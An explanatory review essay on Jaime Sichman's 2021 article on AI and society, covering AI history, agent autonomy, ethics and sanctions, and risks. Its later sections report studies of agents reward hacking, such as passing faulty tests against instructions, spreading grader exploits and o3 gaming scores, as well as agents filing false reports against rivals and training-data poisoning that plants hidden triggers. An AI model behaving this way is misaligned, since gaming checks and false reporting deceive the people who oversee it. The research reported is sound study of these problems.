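# Jaime Simão Sichman's 2021 article "Artificial Intelligence and Society: Advances and Risks"

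## The article's origin and its explanation of what AI is

Jaime Simão Sichman's "Artificial Intelligence and Society: Advances and Risks" (*Inteligência Artificial e sociedade: avanços e riscos*) is a short introduction to artificial intelligence (AI) for Brazilian readers without technical training. It appeared on 30 April 2021 in *Estudos Avançados*, the journal of the Institute of Advanced Studies at the University of São Paulo (USP), on pages 37 to 50 of issue 101.

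Sichman is a professor of computer engineering at USP's engineering school, the Escola Politécnica, and headed his department from 2020 to 2024, according to his profile on the site of FAPESP, the São Paulo state research foundation. He took his first two degrees at USP and finished a doctorate in Grenoble, France, in 1995. His thesis was on social reasoning in multi-agent systems, which are groups of programs that coordinate or cooperate on a problem none of them could solve alone. He did part of that work at a psychology institute in Rome, according to a biography in the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation*. He has worked on the subject ever since, and about half of the 2021 article describes AI as a multi-agent researcher sees it.

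The issue's main dossier was on AI. In the institute's own announcement, *Current status, perspectives, and challenges of artificial intelligence*, Meckien (2021) counts nine articles by 17 researchers from four Brazilian universities, all meant for non-specialists. The dossier opens with an article by Fabio Cozman of USP on the methods of AI research and closes with one by Ricardo Abramovay, also of USP, on the future of work. The journal received Sichman's manuscript on 10 March 2021 and accepted it two days later. That is very little time for outside refereeing, so it seems fair to read the piece as an expert's essay and to check its figures.

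Sichman says in the introduction that he wants the "common reader" (*leitor comum*) to understand the main aspects of AI, how it differs from conventional computing, and how organisations can use it in their work. He also wants to point out the risks that will follow if the people who make, use and regulate the technology do not create a proper space to discuss it. The article begins with history and a description of the field, then covers agents and their autonomy, people and agents working together, and ethical design, and ends with a list of risks.

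### Booms and winters

Sichman dates the start of AI to the summer of 1956, when John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and others met at Dartmouth College in the United States. In their 1955 proposal, which *Intelligence in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reprints, the organisers wanted ten men to work for two months on the conjecture that people could, in principle, describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They conceded that their computers might be too slow and too small, but thought the bigger obstacle was "our inability to write programs" that made full use of the machines.

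In Sichman's account, what followed looks like a sine curve, with great enthusiasm and generous funding, then disappointment and scarce money, then enthusiasm again. Researchers call the low stretches "AI winters", and he dates them to 1975–1980 and 1987–1993. *Inteligência Artificial* (Sichman, 2020), his slides for a lecture on 10 November 2020, instead dates the start of the first winter to 1974. There he also gives reasons that the article leaves out. In the 1970s memory and processing were scarce and expensive, the number of combinations a program had to examine exploded, and Minsky and Seymour Papert published an influential critique of early neural networks. In the late 1980s specialised AI hardware fell behind ordinary desktop computers, and Japan's "fifth generation" computing project missed its targets.

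Rosa Maria Vicari, a computer scientist in Porto Alegre, dates the AI winters differently in the same issue of the journal. In *Influências das Tecnologias da Inteligência Artificial no ensino*, Vicari (2021) names two winters and gives each a single year, 1980 and 1993, the years Sichman's winters end. The two are probably using different criteria. Sichman tracks the mood around AI and its funding, while Vicari means periods when the applications were interesting but the programs could not cope with language comprehension or medical diagnosis.

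The scale of the first AI winter is open to dispute. Sichman and four colleagues wrote in a chapter of Cozman, Plonski and Neri's USP volume *Inteligência Artificial* that funding practically dried up in the 1970s and the AI community shrank. The historian Thomas Haigh found no such shrinkage in membership records. The main American interest group for AI grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to about 3,500 by mid-1978. Funding was cut, but the cuts seem to have affected large projects and laboratories much more than the number of people in the field.

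Sichman gives three causes for the AI boom under way in 2021. First, processing and memory were cheaper than ever. Second, cheap computing made deep neural networks (networks with many layers of simple, adjustable units) practical, and these brought undeniable scientific advances. Third, heavy use of social media and other online services had filled the internet with data to train them on. The list is sound, but it focuses more on resources than on the programming skill that the Dartmouth organisers thought was missing. One of Cozman's slides, which Sichman reused in his lecture, also lists "20 years of hacking and trying things", but the article leaves this out.

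### A description by goals

Sichman declines to define AI. He writes that it has no proper academic definition and that the media tend to supply definitions that are not very precise when a technology excites people. He describes AI as a branch of computer science and engineering that uses different techniques for different problems. He therefore objects to the phrase "company X's AI" and recommends "a system from company X that uses AI techniques" (both translated), though he admits that his version is less appealing.

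The linguist Emily Bender has since made a harsher version of the complaint. Bender (2026) argues that putting protein folding, chess, translation and chatbots under one name is part of the marketing, because it suggests a single flexible thing when they are separate systems, each built for its own purpose. Sichman claims much less, and his wording has held up better. A protein-folding program and a chess program are separate systems, but the general-purpose models of 2026 use a single network to translate, converse and write mathematical proofs.

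Sichman describes AI by its goals rather than defining it, using a description from a 1991 textbook by Elaine Rich and Kevin Knight. He says AI aims to develop systems for tasks that, at the moment, either people do better than machines or conventional computing cannot solve with a viable algorithm. An algorithm is a finite sequence of steps that solves a problem, and he gives a risotto recipe as an example.

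The part about algorithms may be Sichman's own addition, or may come from elsewhere in Rich and Knight's book. Russell and Norvig, in the *Introduction* to the standard AI textbook, quote Rich and Knight as saying only that AI is the study of how to make computers "do things at which, at the moment, people are better". They list this with seven other definitions, sorted by whether they concern thought or behaviour and whether success is measured against human performance or ideal rationality, and place it under human behaviour. The idea is older than Rich and Knight's book, since the Dartmouth organisers had already proposed to work on problems "now reserved for humans".

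To show the limits of ordinary software, Sichman contrasts designing a bridge and running a payroll with choosing a holiday package. The first two have what he calls exact solutions, meaning that following the steps in the right order produces a bridge that withstands the weather and a payroll that meets tax requirements. To choose a holiday, the traveller must decide whether to pick the flight or the hotel first, find the cheapest dates, and check that all the bookings are available and that they can get the time off. Medical diagnosis, dialogue and image recognition are problems of this second kind.

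Sichman's contrast works well as a first sketch, but it treats two difficulties as one. Finding the cheapest trip is an exact problem that is hard because there are so many combinations. Planning a *good* holiday is hard because there is no agreed measure of success, and a faster computer would not supply one. Bridges also fit the contrast imperfectly, since many different designs will stand up. In effect, Sichman's "exact" refers to a procedure with a guaranteed result.

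### Search and prune

Sichman writes that a computer could in theory generate every possible solution and keep the best, but in practice this would almost always take too long. Planning a route between cities, he says, could take hundreds of days of processing. In a note at the end of the article, he assumes that the route passes through eight intermediate cities, that each city has direct links to ten others, and that the computer examines 1,000 alternatives a second.

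With these figures, the search would take less than two weeks, not hundreds of days. Eight cities between the start and the destination make nine legs. With ten choices on each leg, there are a billion routes, and examining 1,000 a second would take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. Sichman specifies breadth-first search, which examines all the one-leg routes, then all the two-leg routes, and so on. Counting those shorter routes brings the total to about 12.9 days. The search would take more than a hundred days only if the trip had at least one more leg.

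| Legs | Routes | Time at 1,000 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10⁸ | 1.2 days |
| 9 | 10⁹ | 11.6 days |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 116 days |
| 11 | 10¹¹ | 3.2 years |
| 12 | 10¹² | 32 years |

The slip doesn't affect his argument, which depends on how fast the time grows. Each extra leg multiplies the work by ten. A computer a thousand times faster would solve the nine-leg trip in 17 minutes, but adding three legs would bring the time back to 11.6 days. Russell and Norvig make the same point about logic. By 1965, programs could in principle solve any solvable problem in logical notation, but a problem with only a few hundred facts can exhaust the resources of any computer that has no guidance on which steps to try first.

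Route planning is a relatively easy example, because a program that keeps only the best route it has found to each city can discard most of the billion routes without losing the best one overall. Problems where a traveller must visit every city on a list once are much harder.

Sichman suggests that people manage such problems by "search and prune" (*busca e poda*). They generate candidate solutions, though almost never all of them, and choose the best according to some criterion. For example, someone booking a holiday looks at a few flights, rules out the hotels far from the beach and takes the best of what is left. Sometimes people also learn, by looking back at how the choice turned out and choosing differently next time.

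This saves an enormous amount of time. If the route planner keeps only the three most promising of the ten links out of each city, nine legs give 3⁹, or 19,683, routes, which the computer can check in about 20 seconds. However, the best route may start down one of the links it ignored.

Search and prune already appeared in the November 2020 slides, in almost the same words. In the article, Sichman adds that people do it innately, a psychological claim for which he cites no source. It may well be roughly right. But Russell and Norvig warn that early AI researchers often confused a program that performs well with a model of how people think. They point to Newell and Simon, who checked their problem-solving program by comparing its steps with those of human subjects. Sichman's explanation of why programs must prune does not depend on whether people do so innately.

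### Four approaches

Sichman therefore sees AI as a collection of models and techniques for problems of this sort, and he groups the main ways of building them into four paradigms. He describes each in a few abstract lines, but the lecture slides give more examples.

In the symbolic approach, people write down what they know about a subject in a formal language, and the program draws conclusions from it by rules of inference. The premises of Sichman's example in the lecture, a small legal case, are that any American who sells weapons to a hostile nation is a criminal, that missiles are weapons, that Cuba counts as hostile because it is a political enemy of the United States, and that an American named West sold Cuba the missile it has. From these the program derives that West is a criminal. Anyone can inspect the reasoning, but somebody has to write all the rules first. In the chapter on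 the history of Brazilian AI, Sichman and his co-authors call this modelling of knowledge the great difficulty of the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, such as MYCIN, which diagnosed bacterial infections and proposed treatments.

The connectionist approach replaces the rules with a network of artificial neurons that learns from examples how to get from input to output. To teach a network to recognise cats, engineers show it thousands of labelled photographs, and after each wrong guess a training procedure slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections to reduce the error. Sichman's slides give two descriptions of such a network. The one labelled "romantic" is that it is a technique inspired by the brain, and the one labelled "mathematical" is that it approximates a function by non-linear regression, which means fitting a very flexible curve to data. The article keeps both descriptions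 and introduces the second with "mathematically", but it unfortunately drops the label "romantic", which would have helped general readers judge how much weight to give the comparison with the brain.

Evolutionary programs treat candidate solutions as individuals in a population. The program scores each one with a "fitness function", keeps the fittest, and recombines and mutates them to make the next generation. Vicari gives an example from her own group, which builds software to teach logic. The group uses a genetic algorithm, the best-known kind of evolutionary program, to generate the possible solutions to an exercise, so that the tutoring software can find the student's line of reasoning among them. This use is unusual because the group wants all the solutions, not just the fittest.

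The probabilistic approach is for reasoning under uncertainty, which Sichman illustrates with a burglar alarm example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. On any given day, the chance of a burglary is 0.1% and that of an earthquake is 0.2%. Either can set off the alarm, though a burglary is far more likely to. Two neighbours, João and Maria, may telephone when they hear it. João calls 90% of the time if the alarm rings and 5% of the time if it does not, while Maria calls 70% and 1% of the time. The diagram of causes also shows that once it is known whether the alarm rang, João's call gives no further information about whether Maria will call. By these figures, a call from João alone raises the probability of a burglary from 0.1% to only about 1.6%, because false calls are much more common than burglaries. If Maria calls too, the probability rises to about 28%.

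### The description in December 2026

Sichman notes that programs can use these techniques singly or together. AlphaProof, a system that Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, combines two of them. It is built around a neural network, a connectionist technique, and writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step by symbolic rules. It solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, including the hardest.

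Only five contestants solved that hardest problem, and by December 2026 general-purpose models write proofs too, so it is hard to maintain that people are simply better at proving theorems. Taken literally, Rich and Knight's phrase would now exclude theorem proving from AI just when AI had become very good at it. Because the phrase includes the words "at the moment", every success takes a task off the list. Sichman's other criterion works much better. Trying every possible proof in turn would almost always take far too long, so a system that finds one by other means still counts as AI.

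## How much autonomy to give machines, and the safeguards proposed

Sichman builds the rest of his article on the idea of an agent. He dates the concept to 1995 and credits it with bringing together AI's scattered techniques, because researchers could now ask how to combine them in a single system and how several such systems might work on a problem together. His example of a multi-agent system is a set of autonomous cars. Each car can find the best route for its own passenger, but the cars must also coordinate to avoid accidents.

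Sichman quotes two definitions of an agent. In 1997, the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge defined it as a self-contained computer system that can act flexibly and autonomously in its environment to meet its objectives. In a 2004 tutorial, Sichman and Olivier Boissier described it as a real or virtual entity that is autonomous, proactive, reactive and social, can carry out organised activity to reach its goals, and may interact with users. A car driving alone on a test track could meet Wooldridge's definition, but Sichman and Boissier also require it to be able to deal with others.

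Both definitions contain the word "autonomous", and neither specifies what the agent is autonomous from.

### Four kinds of autonomy

In his 1995 thesis, Sichman found that AI researchers used the word "autonomy" in at least four very different senses, nearly all of which defined it in relation to something else.

Autonomy from *design* means that an agent exists independently of other agents. Sichman writes that this idea later took shape as service-based computing. An online payment service, for instance, keeps running whether or not any particular shop is using it. Roboticists usually mean autonomy from the *environment*. A delivery robot has this if it can cope with a building it perceives imperfectly, where people move the furniture and its actions don't always have the predicted effect.

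An agent has autonomy with respect to its *goals* if it can reach them by itself and cooperates only when that might improve the result. For example, a robot that can carry a box upstairs alone might accept a second robot's help to go faster. Autonomy with respect to *motivations* goes further, because the agent decides whether to take on anyone else's goals. Sichman, following the Italian researcher Cristiano Castelfranchi, says that such an agent is not necessarily benevolent. A diary program of this kind could refuse another program's request to move a meeting.

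Sichman considers autonomy of motivation the most contentious kind for present and future uses of AI. He doesn't explain why, but it is probably because this kind concerns whose purposes a machine serves, while the other three concern what it can do without help.

Sichman compares two machines to show where the limits of autonomy might lie. It may be fine for a robot vacuum cleaner to be autonomous, since nobody needs to tell it which part of the floor to clean first. But he thinks a travel-booking agent should perhaps suggest options and not buy anything until the user confirms.

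By Sichman's definitions, neither the vacuum cleaner nor the automated travel agent clearly has autonomy of motivation. A vacuum cleaner that chooses where to start is still serving its owner's goal, whereas one with autonomy of motivation might decide not to clean. A travel agent that buys a ticket without asking is also serving the traveller's goal. The comparison better illustrates how the consequences of mistakes differ. If the vacuum cleaner starts in the wrong room, its owner loses a few minutes, but a wrong ticket may cost the whole fare. Asking for confirmation lets the traveller check the ticket before a purchase that is hard to undo.

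Sichman also quotes Virginia Dignum, whose 2019 book on responsible AI he calls seminal. Dignum considers "autonomous system" a misnomer because no system is autonomous in every situation and for every task. On this view, autonomy depends on the machine, the task and the surroundings, and designers have to build it in deliberately.

### Trust, and decisions made by machines

The autonomy granted to a machine can change over time. Sichman reports a 2000 proposal by Rino Falcone and Castelfranchi to give artificial agents different degrees of autonomy, according to measures of trust based on their past interactions. He compares this to a supervisor who at first explains experimental procedures to a research student in detail, then, after enough successes, lets the student plan some of the work. Sichman also worked on this kind of planning autonomy in a 2020 paper with A. V. Maia on organisations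 of agents.

The proposal is sensible, but a track record is good evidence only about similar work. A user whose travel agent has booked fifty domestic flights without trouble still knows little about how it would handle a complicated trip through four countries.

Sichman then turns to organisations that contain both people and machines, which he calls sociotechnical systems. Eric Trist, Ken Bamforth and Fred Emery of the Tavistock Institute in London coined the term from their study of workers in English coal mines. Sichman dates the term to the era of the Second World War. The approach treats an organisation as social and technical elements that work together and produce psychological and social results as well as physical products. It aims for good social and technical results, whereas conventional methods expect people to adjust to the technology.

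Sichman writes that call centres and banks have worked this way for at least two decades. In most cases, the technology supplies information and a person decides. People can sometimes appeal against a mistaken decision, and the organisation may sanction those involved so that it does better in future. With AI, the technology could make some of the decisions itself. He calls this change neither good nor bad in itself, but says the systems will then need other properties of human interaction.

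When a bank clerk wrongly refuses a loan, the customer can ask why and complain to a manager, who can reverse the decision and reprimand the clerk. If a program refuses the loan, none of this happens unless the bank has arranged it. Someone needs the authority to overrule the program, and there must be a way to change how it treats the next customer.

### Ethics in three places

Sichman draws his safeguards mainly from Dignum, who wants ethics to enter AI in three ways. Design teams should anticipate what a system could do to individuals and societies. The system itself should be able to reason about ethics. The people who design and develop it should follow a code of conduct, backed by regulation and certification, as members of other professions already do.

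Dignum proposes three principles for the design process, known as ART. In Sichman's summary, *accountability* means that the system can explain and justify its decisions to the people it interacts with. *Responsibility* concerns the role of people, and requires a way to link a decision to the data behind it and to the actions of the people involved. *Transparency* means that others can inspect and reproduce how the system reaches decisions and check where its data came from. In the loan example, the customer would get a reason, the bank could trace the error to whoever caused it, and an inspector could rerun the case.

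The computer scientist Luís Lamb makes a similar division in *Ética em IA e IA ética* (2024). He separates ethics in AI, a branch of applied ethics, from ethical AI, meaning technology that behaves according to values that society has agreed on. He also reports that less than 1% of papers at the main AI conferences between 1969 and 2017 dealt with ethical impact. Sichman may well be right that researchers have worked on norms and values in agents for more than twenty years, but they were a small minority.

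Sichman considers transparency necessary for agents to explain their decisions. In 2021 the difficulty was deep learning, because users can make little sense of a neural network's internal parameters. He describes explainable AI as systems with a built-in process for giving users information about their models and decisions, and points to a 2018 workshop in Stockholm where adding explanations to deep learning was a central theme. Language models have since made fluent explanations easy to get, but these are harder to trust because the models' workings remain a black box and the stated reasons can leave out the actual causes.

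### Agents that judge and agents that punish

Sichman mentions two ways to build morality into an agent's own decisions. In 2002 Ana Bazzan and colleagues gave moral sentiments to agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both would do better by cooperating. The second approach, from Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier's *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (2016), is an explicit reasoning procedure that an agent can use to judge its own actions and those of others.

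The agent starts with its desires and its beliefs about the situation. From these it works out which actions it wants to take and which are possible. It then applies moral rules to find which actions are good. Finally, it uses a ranked list of ethical principles to settle conflicts between what is good, what it wants and what it can do.

The main character in the demonstration by Cointe and colleagues is Robin Hood, who wants to steal from the rich and court Marian. One of his moral rules approves of generosity to the poor. His top principle is to do something moral, desired and possible, but no action meets all three conditions. He therefore gives to Paul, the one person he believes to be poor, because only that action satisfies his next principle. Robin then learns that Little John has given money to Peter, which he judges unethical based on his own beliefs. When the program substitutes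 Little John's beliefs, in which Peter is poor and Paul is rich, Robin judges the gift ethical.

This makes disagreements easy to locate, since Robin and Little John differ about a fact and not about generosity. But someone has to write out all the beliefs, rules and principles by hand, and the model has no degrees of right and wrong. In *A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior*, Chaput, Duval and colleagues (2021) later combined judging agents with agents that learn. In a simulated electricity grid, the learning agents adapted to the judges' rules, even when the rules changed.

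Judgement alone does not prevent misbehaviour, so Sichman also wants governance mechanisms that can sanction agents when they depart from expected behaviour. He cites a paper he co-wrote, *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems* (Nardin, Balke-Visser et al., 2016). The paper defines a sanction as a negative or positive reaction to breaking or keeping a norm, so rewards also count.

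Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, give a clear account of the mechanism. It has two stores of information, *De Jure* for the norms and their possible sanctions, and *De Facto* for the history of sanctions and their outcomes. Five functions use them:

- The Detector notices actions that the norms cover.
- The Evaluator decides whether an action breaks or follows a norm and, with the history in view, picks a sanction if one is needed.
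- The Executor applies it.
- The Controller watches whether it worked.
- The Legislator revises the norms and sanctions in the light of the results.

Designers could instead make violations impossible, as a locked turnstile does for passengers without a ticket. Sanctions such as fines suit Sichman's approach because they preserve the agents' autonomy, leaving them free to break a rule and pay the fine. They also allow exceptions. In an example by Yan and colleagues, an agent called Alice has three seconds to complete a task and faces a fine if she is late, unless she has an emergency. Another agent, Bob, must collect the fine within two seconds or face removal from the system, so the enforcer is also subject to norms.

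De Lima, Nardin and Sichman (2019), in *Gavel*, turned the idea into software that lets agents choose the most suitable sanction. They demonstrated it in a public goods game, where players decide how much to contribute to a common pot.

Sichman's own contributions are the classification of autonomy and, with colleagues, the organisational definition of an agent and the work on planning autonomy and sanctions. He reports with approval other people's proposals on autonomy based on trust, sociotechnical systems, responsible AI, ART and ethical judgement. He recommends no specific law and no policy for Brazil. The article's keywords include "regulation of autonomous systems" (translated), but he seems to mean norms inside such systems at least as much as legislation.

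### Norms and today's agents

Researchers working on classic multi-agent systems wrote norms in formal logic. According to *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), agents built on language models are usually given norms in ordinary language, which saves a great deal of work but raises the question of whether the agents will follow them.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and six frontier models. The agents received programming problems in which one visible test was faulty, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions forbade them to tailor code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made its program pass the faulty test anyway. In the team experiments, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' code,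 usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it.

The results below come from separate experiments with one model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work (working alone) | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat and a teammate's warning | 20% |
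| A cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw the cheats also cheated. Cheating also spread without any labels. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Written norms were not enough on their own. Every agent had the rule in its instructions, but most ignored it once they could see in the record that the system had tolerated a violation. Vaid thinks the acceptance worked as permission, but the cheat also gave agents a working method, which may explain why many copied even rejected cheats. Behavior varied greatly between models, however, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

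The experiments also show a problem with basing trust on past interactions. A supervisor who watched gpt-5.6-luna work alone would see it follow the rule 93% of the time and might reasonably give it more freedom. But that history would be of almost no use for predicting how the model would behave in a team with one successful cheat on record.

The results provide much less evidence about sanctions. A rejected cheater lost only the acceptance of its work, and when the labels came from the automatic tests, honest programs that failed the faulty test got the same label. Vaid came closest to a sanction by adding a line to the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheater "was penalized". This cut copying from 96% to 68%. The line did not specify the penalty, and since the reversal and the penalty appeared together, their effects cannot be separated. The Legislator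 in Nardin and colleagues' model would have adjusted the penalty when most agents went on cheating, but nobody did so here.

In a Google DeepMind experiment, some agents detected cheating but could not stop it because they lacked the tools to punish it. The experiment had 100 agents working on mathematical proofs, and one found a way to fool the automatic grader. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the trick spread through a shared library of accepted proofs. The technology site tbreak reports that about 24% of the agents acted as whistleblowers by checking fakes, warning others and filing complaints.

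Such tools create new problems. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, let agents report one another for breaking norms, with removal from the system as the sanction. The agents marketed products on social media, competed as chatbots or fished in a shared lake. The researchers made half of them bad actors, either by training a model on harmful material, such as bad medical advice, or by telling it to win at all costs. When every report led to immediate removal, bad agents filed false reports against their competitors. When the bad agents had been trained on harmful material, the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones in the marketing and chatbot settings.

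Ye and Steinhardt got better results by giving each agent a reputation as a reporter. In the simple version, the reputation equals (2 + v) / (3 + v + f), where v is the number of the agent's reports that a checking program upheld and f is the number it rejected. A new agent starts at 0.67. An agent with ten true and ten false reports still has 0.52, so it can hide its abuse among honest reports. The improved version counts each false report more heavily than the last. If the first counts as three, the second as six and so on, the same agent falls to 0.07 and its reports have almost no effect. This version came first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent.

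It is close to Falcone and Castelfranchi's idea of trust, but past failures count more heavily. Ye and Steinhardt mainly measured whether the system removed the right agents, not whether the threat of removal made the others behave better.

Punishing others can also leave the punisher worse off. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had language models play a public goods game in which they could spend tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on punishment took three from its target. Everyone gains if someone punishes the free-riders, but each player does better if someone else spends the tokens. The models built for step-by-step reasoning tended to become free-riders themselves.

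## The risks the article names, and how its judgements have held up

Near the end of the article, Sichman lists five classes of risk: bugs, cyberattacks, systems that follow commands too literally, problems when people and machines share control, and effects on jobs and the economy. He takes them from *Rise of Concerns About AI*, a 2015 opinion piece by the American computer scientists Dietterich and Horvitz. He adds that the last three deserve more attention because they are more specific to AI.

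That ranking is Sichman's own. Dietterich and Horvitz wanted more work on all five risks, and the priorities they named for researchers and funders were software quality, cybersecurity, and people and computers working together. Sichman puts two of those three at the bottom of his ranking. He translates their descriptions closely but shortens them, and some of his cuts make the ranking look better than it is.

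### Bugs and attacks

On bugs, Sichman keeps Dietterich and Horvitz's comparison with autopilot and spacecraft software, and their advice to test AI systems just as carefully. He omits their view that it would be hard to guarantee that a system built by machine learning behaves properly, or that any AI system copes with situations nobody foresaw. A network trained to recognise cats, unlike a payroll program, has no lines of code about its task that a programmer can read and correct. Sichman also omits their suggestion of adding a second process that watches the system and steps in when it departs from its designers' intentions.

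Ordinary programming errors can also be harder to notice in an AI system than in, for example, a payroll program, where somebody can check a wrong total. A faulty chatbot may just give slightly worse answers for a few weeks. In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of three bugs in the software that runs its Claude models. One sent requests to wrongly configured servers, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to one model. The company's tests missed the problem, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes.

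On cyberattacks, Sichman repeats that AI systems are as vulnerable as any other software. He leaves out a sentence about the new openings for attack that AI creates, but keeps its example, in which an adversary changes how a system behaves by tampering with its training data. This is a poor example of a risk AI shares with other software, since an ordinary program, such as one that runs payroll, has no training data.

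The example has also become more worrying. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of four sizes and found that about 250 tampered documents were enough to plant a hidden fault in every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest, the tampered text was 0.00016% of the total. The fault was fairly harmless (the models wrote gibberish when given a particular phrase), and the models were small by commercial standards. Still, the result counts against researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would have protected large models because they train on so much text.

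### Commands taken literally

Sichman's third class of risk is named after the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and can't make it stop. Dietterich and Horvitz imagine a passenger who tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and the car drives at 125 miles an hour. Sichman leaves out this example but gives their remedy, which is that the system should reason about what people intend and consider whether most people would find the requested behaviour normal or reasonable.

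Sichman omits a second remedy, which is for the system to recognise when it should stop and ask. The travel agent in his article, which asks before it buys, would have illustrated this well.

Language models have largely removed the crude version of this risk, because they are good at guessing what a person means. The remaining risk is that a system understands the intention and does something else. In June 2025 METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had exploited flaws in the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30%) at a set of research-engineering tasks. In one case, o3 was asked to write a fast program but instead found and returned the answer that the scoring software had already calculated. METR asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour fitted the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. Vaid's agents, which copied a forbidden trick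 from their teammates, are a later example.

So reasoning about intentions is necessary but not enough. A system can pass that test and still pursue the score.

### Shared control

Shared autonomy means that control passes back and forth between a person and an AI system. Sichman writes that this is difficult when the handover must be quick, but he doesn't explain why. He leaves out Dietterich and Horvitz's example of airline accidents in which pilots misunderstood the situation as they took over from the autopilot. A pilot who hasn't been watching very closely won't know in detail what the aircraft is doing and may decide badly. Dietterich and Horvitz hoped that AI could help by predicting when it would need a person and giving that person the critical information.

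More recent evidence suggests that people may also gradually lose skills when they rely on AI. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of Polish doctors who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In the examinations they did without AI, the share of patients in whom they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% before they began using it to 22.4% afterwards. The study compared different patients at different times, so something else may explain part of the drop. But if the effect is real, the doctors need practice at looking for growths themselves, and a briefing at the moment of handover, which could help a pilot who has lost track of a flight, won't fix the problem.

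### Jobs in Brazil

For the fifth class, Sichman keeps the call for policies that spread the gains from AI broadly, but drops the claim that automation was already partly responsible for the growing gap between output per person and median wages. In Dietterich and Horvitz's video about the paper, Dietterich states the worry more bluntly, asking whether a very small part of the population will control the systems and take all the financial benefit.

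The best Brazilian evidence so far comes from Duque's *Inteligência artificial generativa e mercado de trabalho no Brasil*. It reports that nearly 30 million Brazilians, 29.6% of those in work, had jobs with some exposure to generative AI in the third quarter of 2025, meaning that the technology could do some of their tasks. To look for actual effects, Duque used data from just before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 to predict how likely people were to work in a highly exposed occupation, based on their age, sex, schooling, race and place of residence. He then compared more and less exposed groups up to mid-2025. Among people aged 18 to 29, employment and pay fell in the more exposed groups relative to the others, but the effects were mostly close to zero for people aged 30 to 59.

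The pattern is plausible, since one would expect chatbots to replace people in entry-level office work first. But the estimate is fragile. Duque has only three quarters of data from before ChatGPT, from which he estimates a trend and subtracts it from the results for the next eleven quarters. A small error in that trend would be eleven times as large by the end. Predicted exposure also depends heavily on schooling, so anything that helped less-educated young people after 2022, such as a higher minimum wage, could look like harm from AI.

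Brazil shows no general collapse in employment. IBGE (2026), the national statistics agency, puts unemployment at 5.4% in April to June 2026, down from 5.8% a year earlier, with about 103.1 million people in work. The labour ministry, MTE, counted 2.7 million unemployed people aged 18 to 24 in the first quarter of 2026, among the lowest figures since 2012. These figures are consistent with Duque, because exposed young people can fall behind others while total employment grows.

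*Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites an estimate by the International Labour Organization and the World Bank that generative AI could affect 26–38% of jobs in Latin America but puts only 2–5% at serious risk of automation. About 17 million jobs that could become more productive are held by workers who lack adequate digital access. That figure may matter more to Sichman's concern about sharing the gains than the number of jobs at risk.

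### The ranking, and what the list leaves out

Sichman's ranking puts some risks that are particular to AI too low and others that aren't too high. Tampering with training data is about as particular to AI as a risk can be, but he puts it in the lower group. He puts shared autonomy and the displacement of workers in the higher group, although the standard example of shared autonomy is the aircraft autopilot, which is mostly conventional software, and machines were displacing workers long before computers existed. In that group, only the sorcerer's apprentice fits his criterion reasonably well.

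The ranking makes some sense as advice to managers about what they were probably neglecting. Software companies already employ testers and security staff, whereas in 2021 few organisations had anyone whose job was to think about handovers of control between people and machines, or about machines that follow instructions too literally. However, familiar risks such as bugs and security breaches can still do the most damage.

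The list omits bias and opacity, two topics that dominate public discussion of AI. The article mentions bias only in a closing quotation from Dignum, who says that machine classification raises questions about privacy and prejudice. It discusses opacity at more length, under ART and explainable AI, but Sichman doesn't count it as a risk. Both omissions come from Dietterich and Horvitz's list, which was already six years old when the article appeared.

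An article in the same issue by André Carvalho, a computer scientist at USP's São Carlos campus, covers both topics. *Inteligência Artificial: riscos, benefícios e uso responsável* (Carvalho, 2021) has separate sections on jobs, fairness, transparency, privacy and regulation. Carvalho explains that a learning algorithm looks for patterns in data and reinforces them, so if the patterns are prejudiced, the model will be too. Deleting the sensitive variable may not help. For example, if racial groups have different incomes, a model that uses income is also using race indirectly. On privacy, he reports a 2015 study in which a model needed only ten of a person's "likes" on a social network to judge their personality better than a colleague could, and 300 to do better than a spouse.

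Carvalho tells a story that illustrates the problem of literal commands, though he has no section on them. A Californian law required motorcyclists to wear a shatterproof helmet, firmly fastened. A policeman stopped a bareheaded rider but couldn't fine him, because the helmet was firmly fastened to his knee. Carvalho uses the story to show that legislators must write clearly, and anyone who specifies a goal for a machine has the same difficulty.

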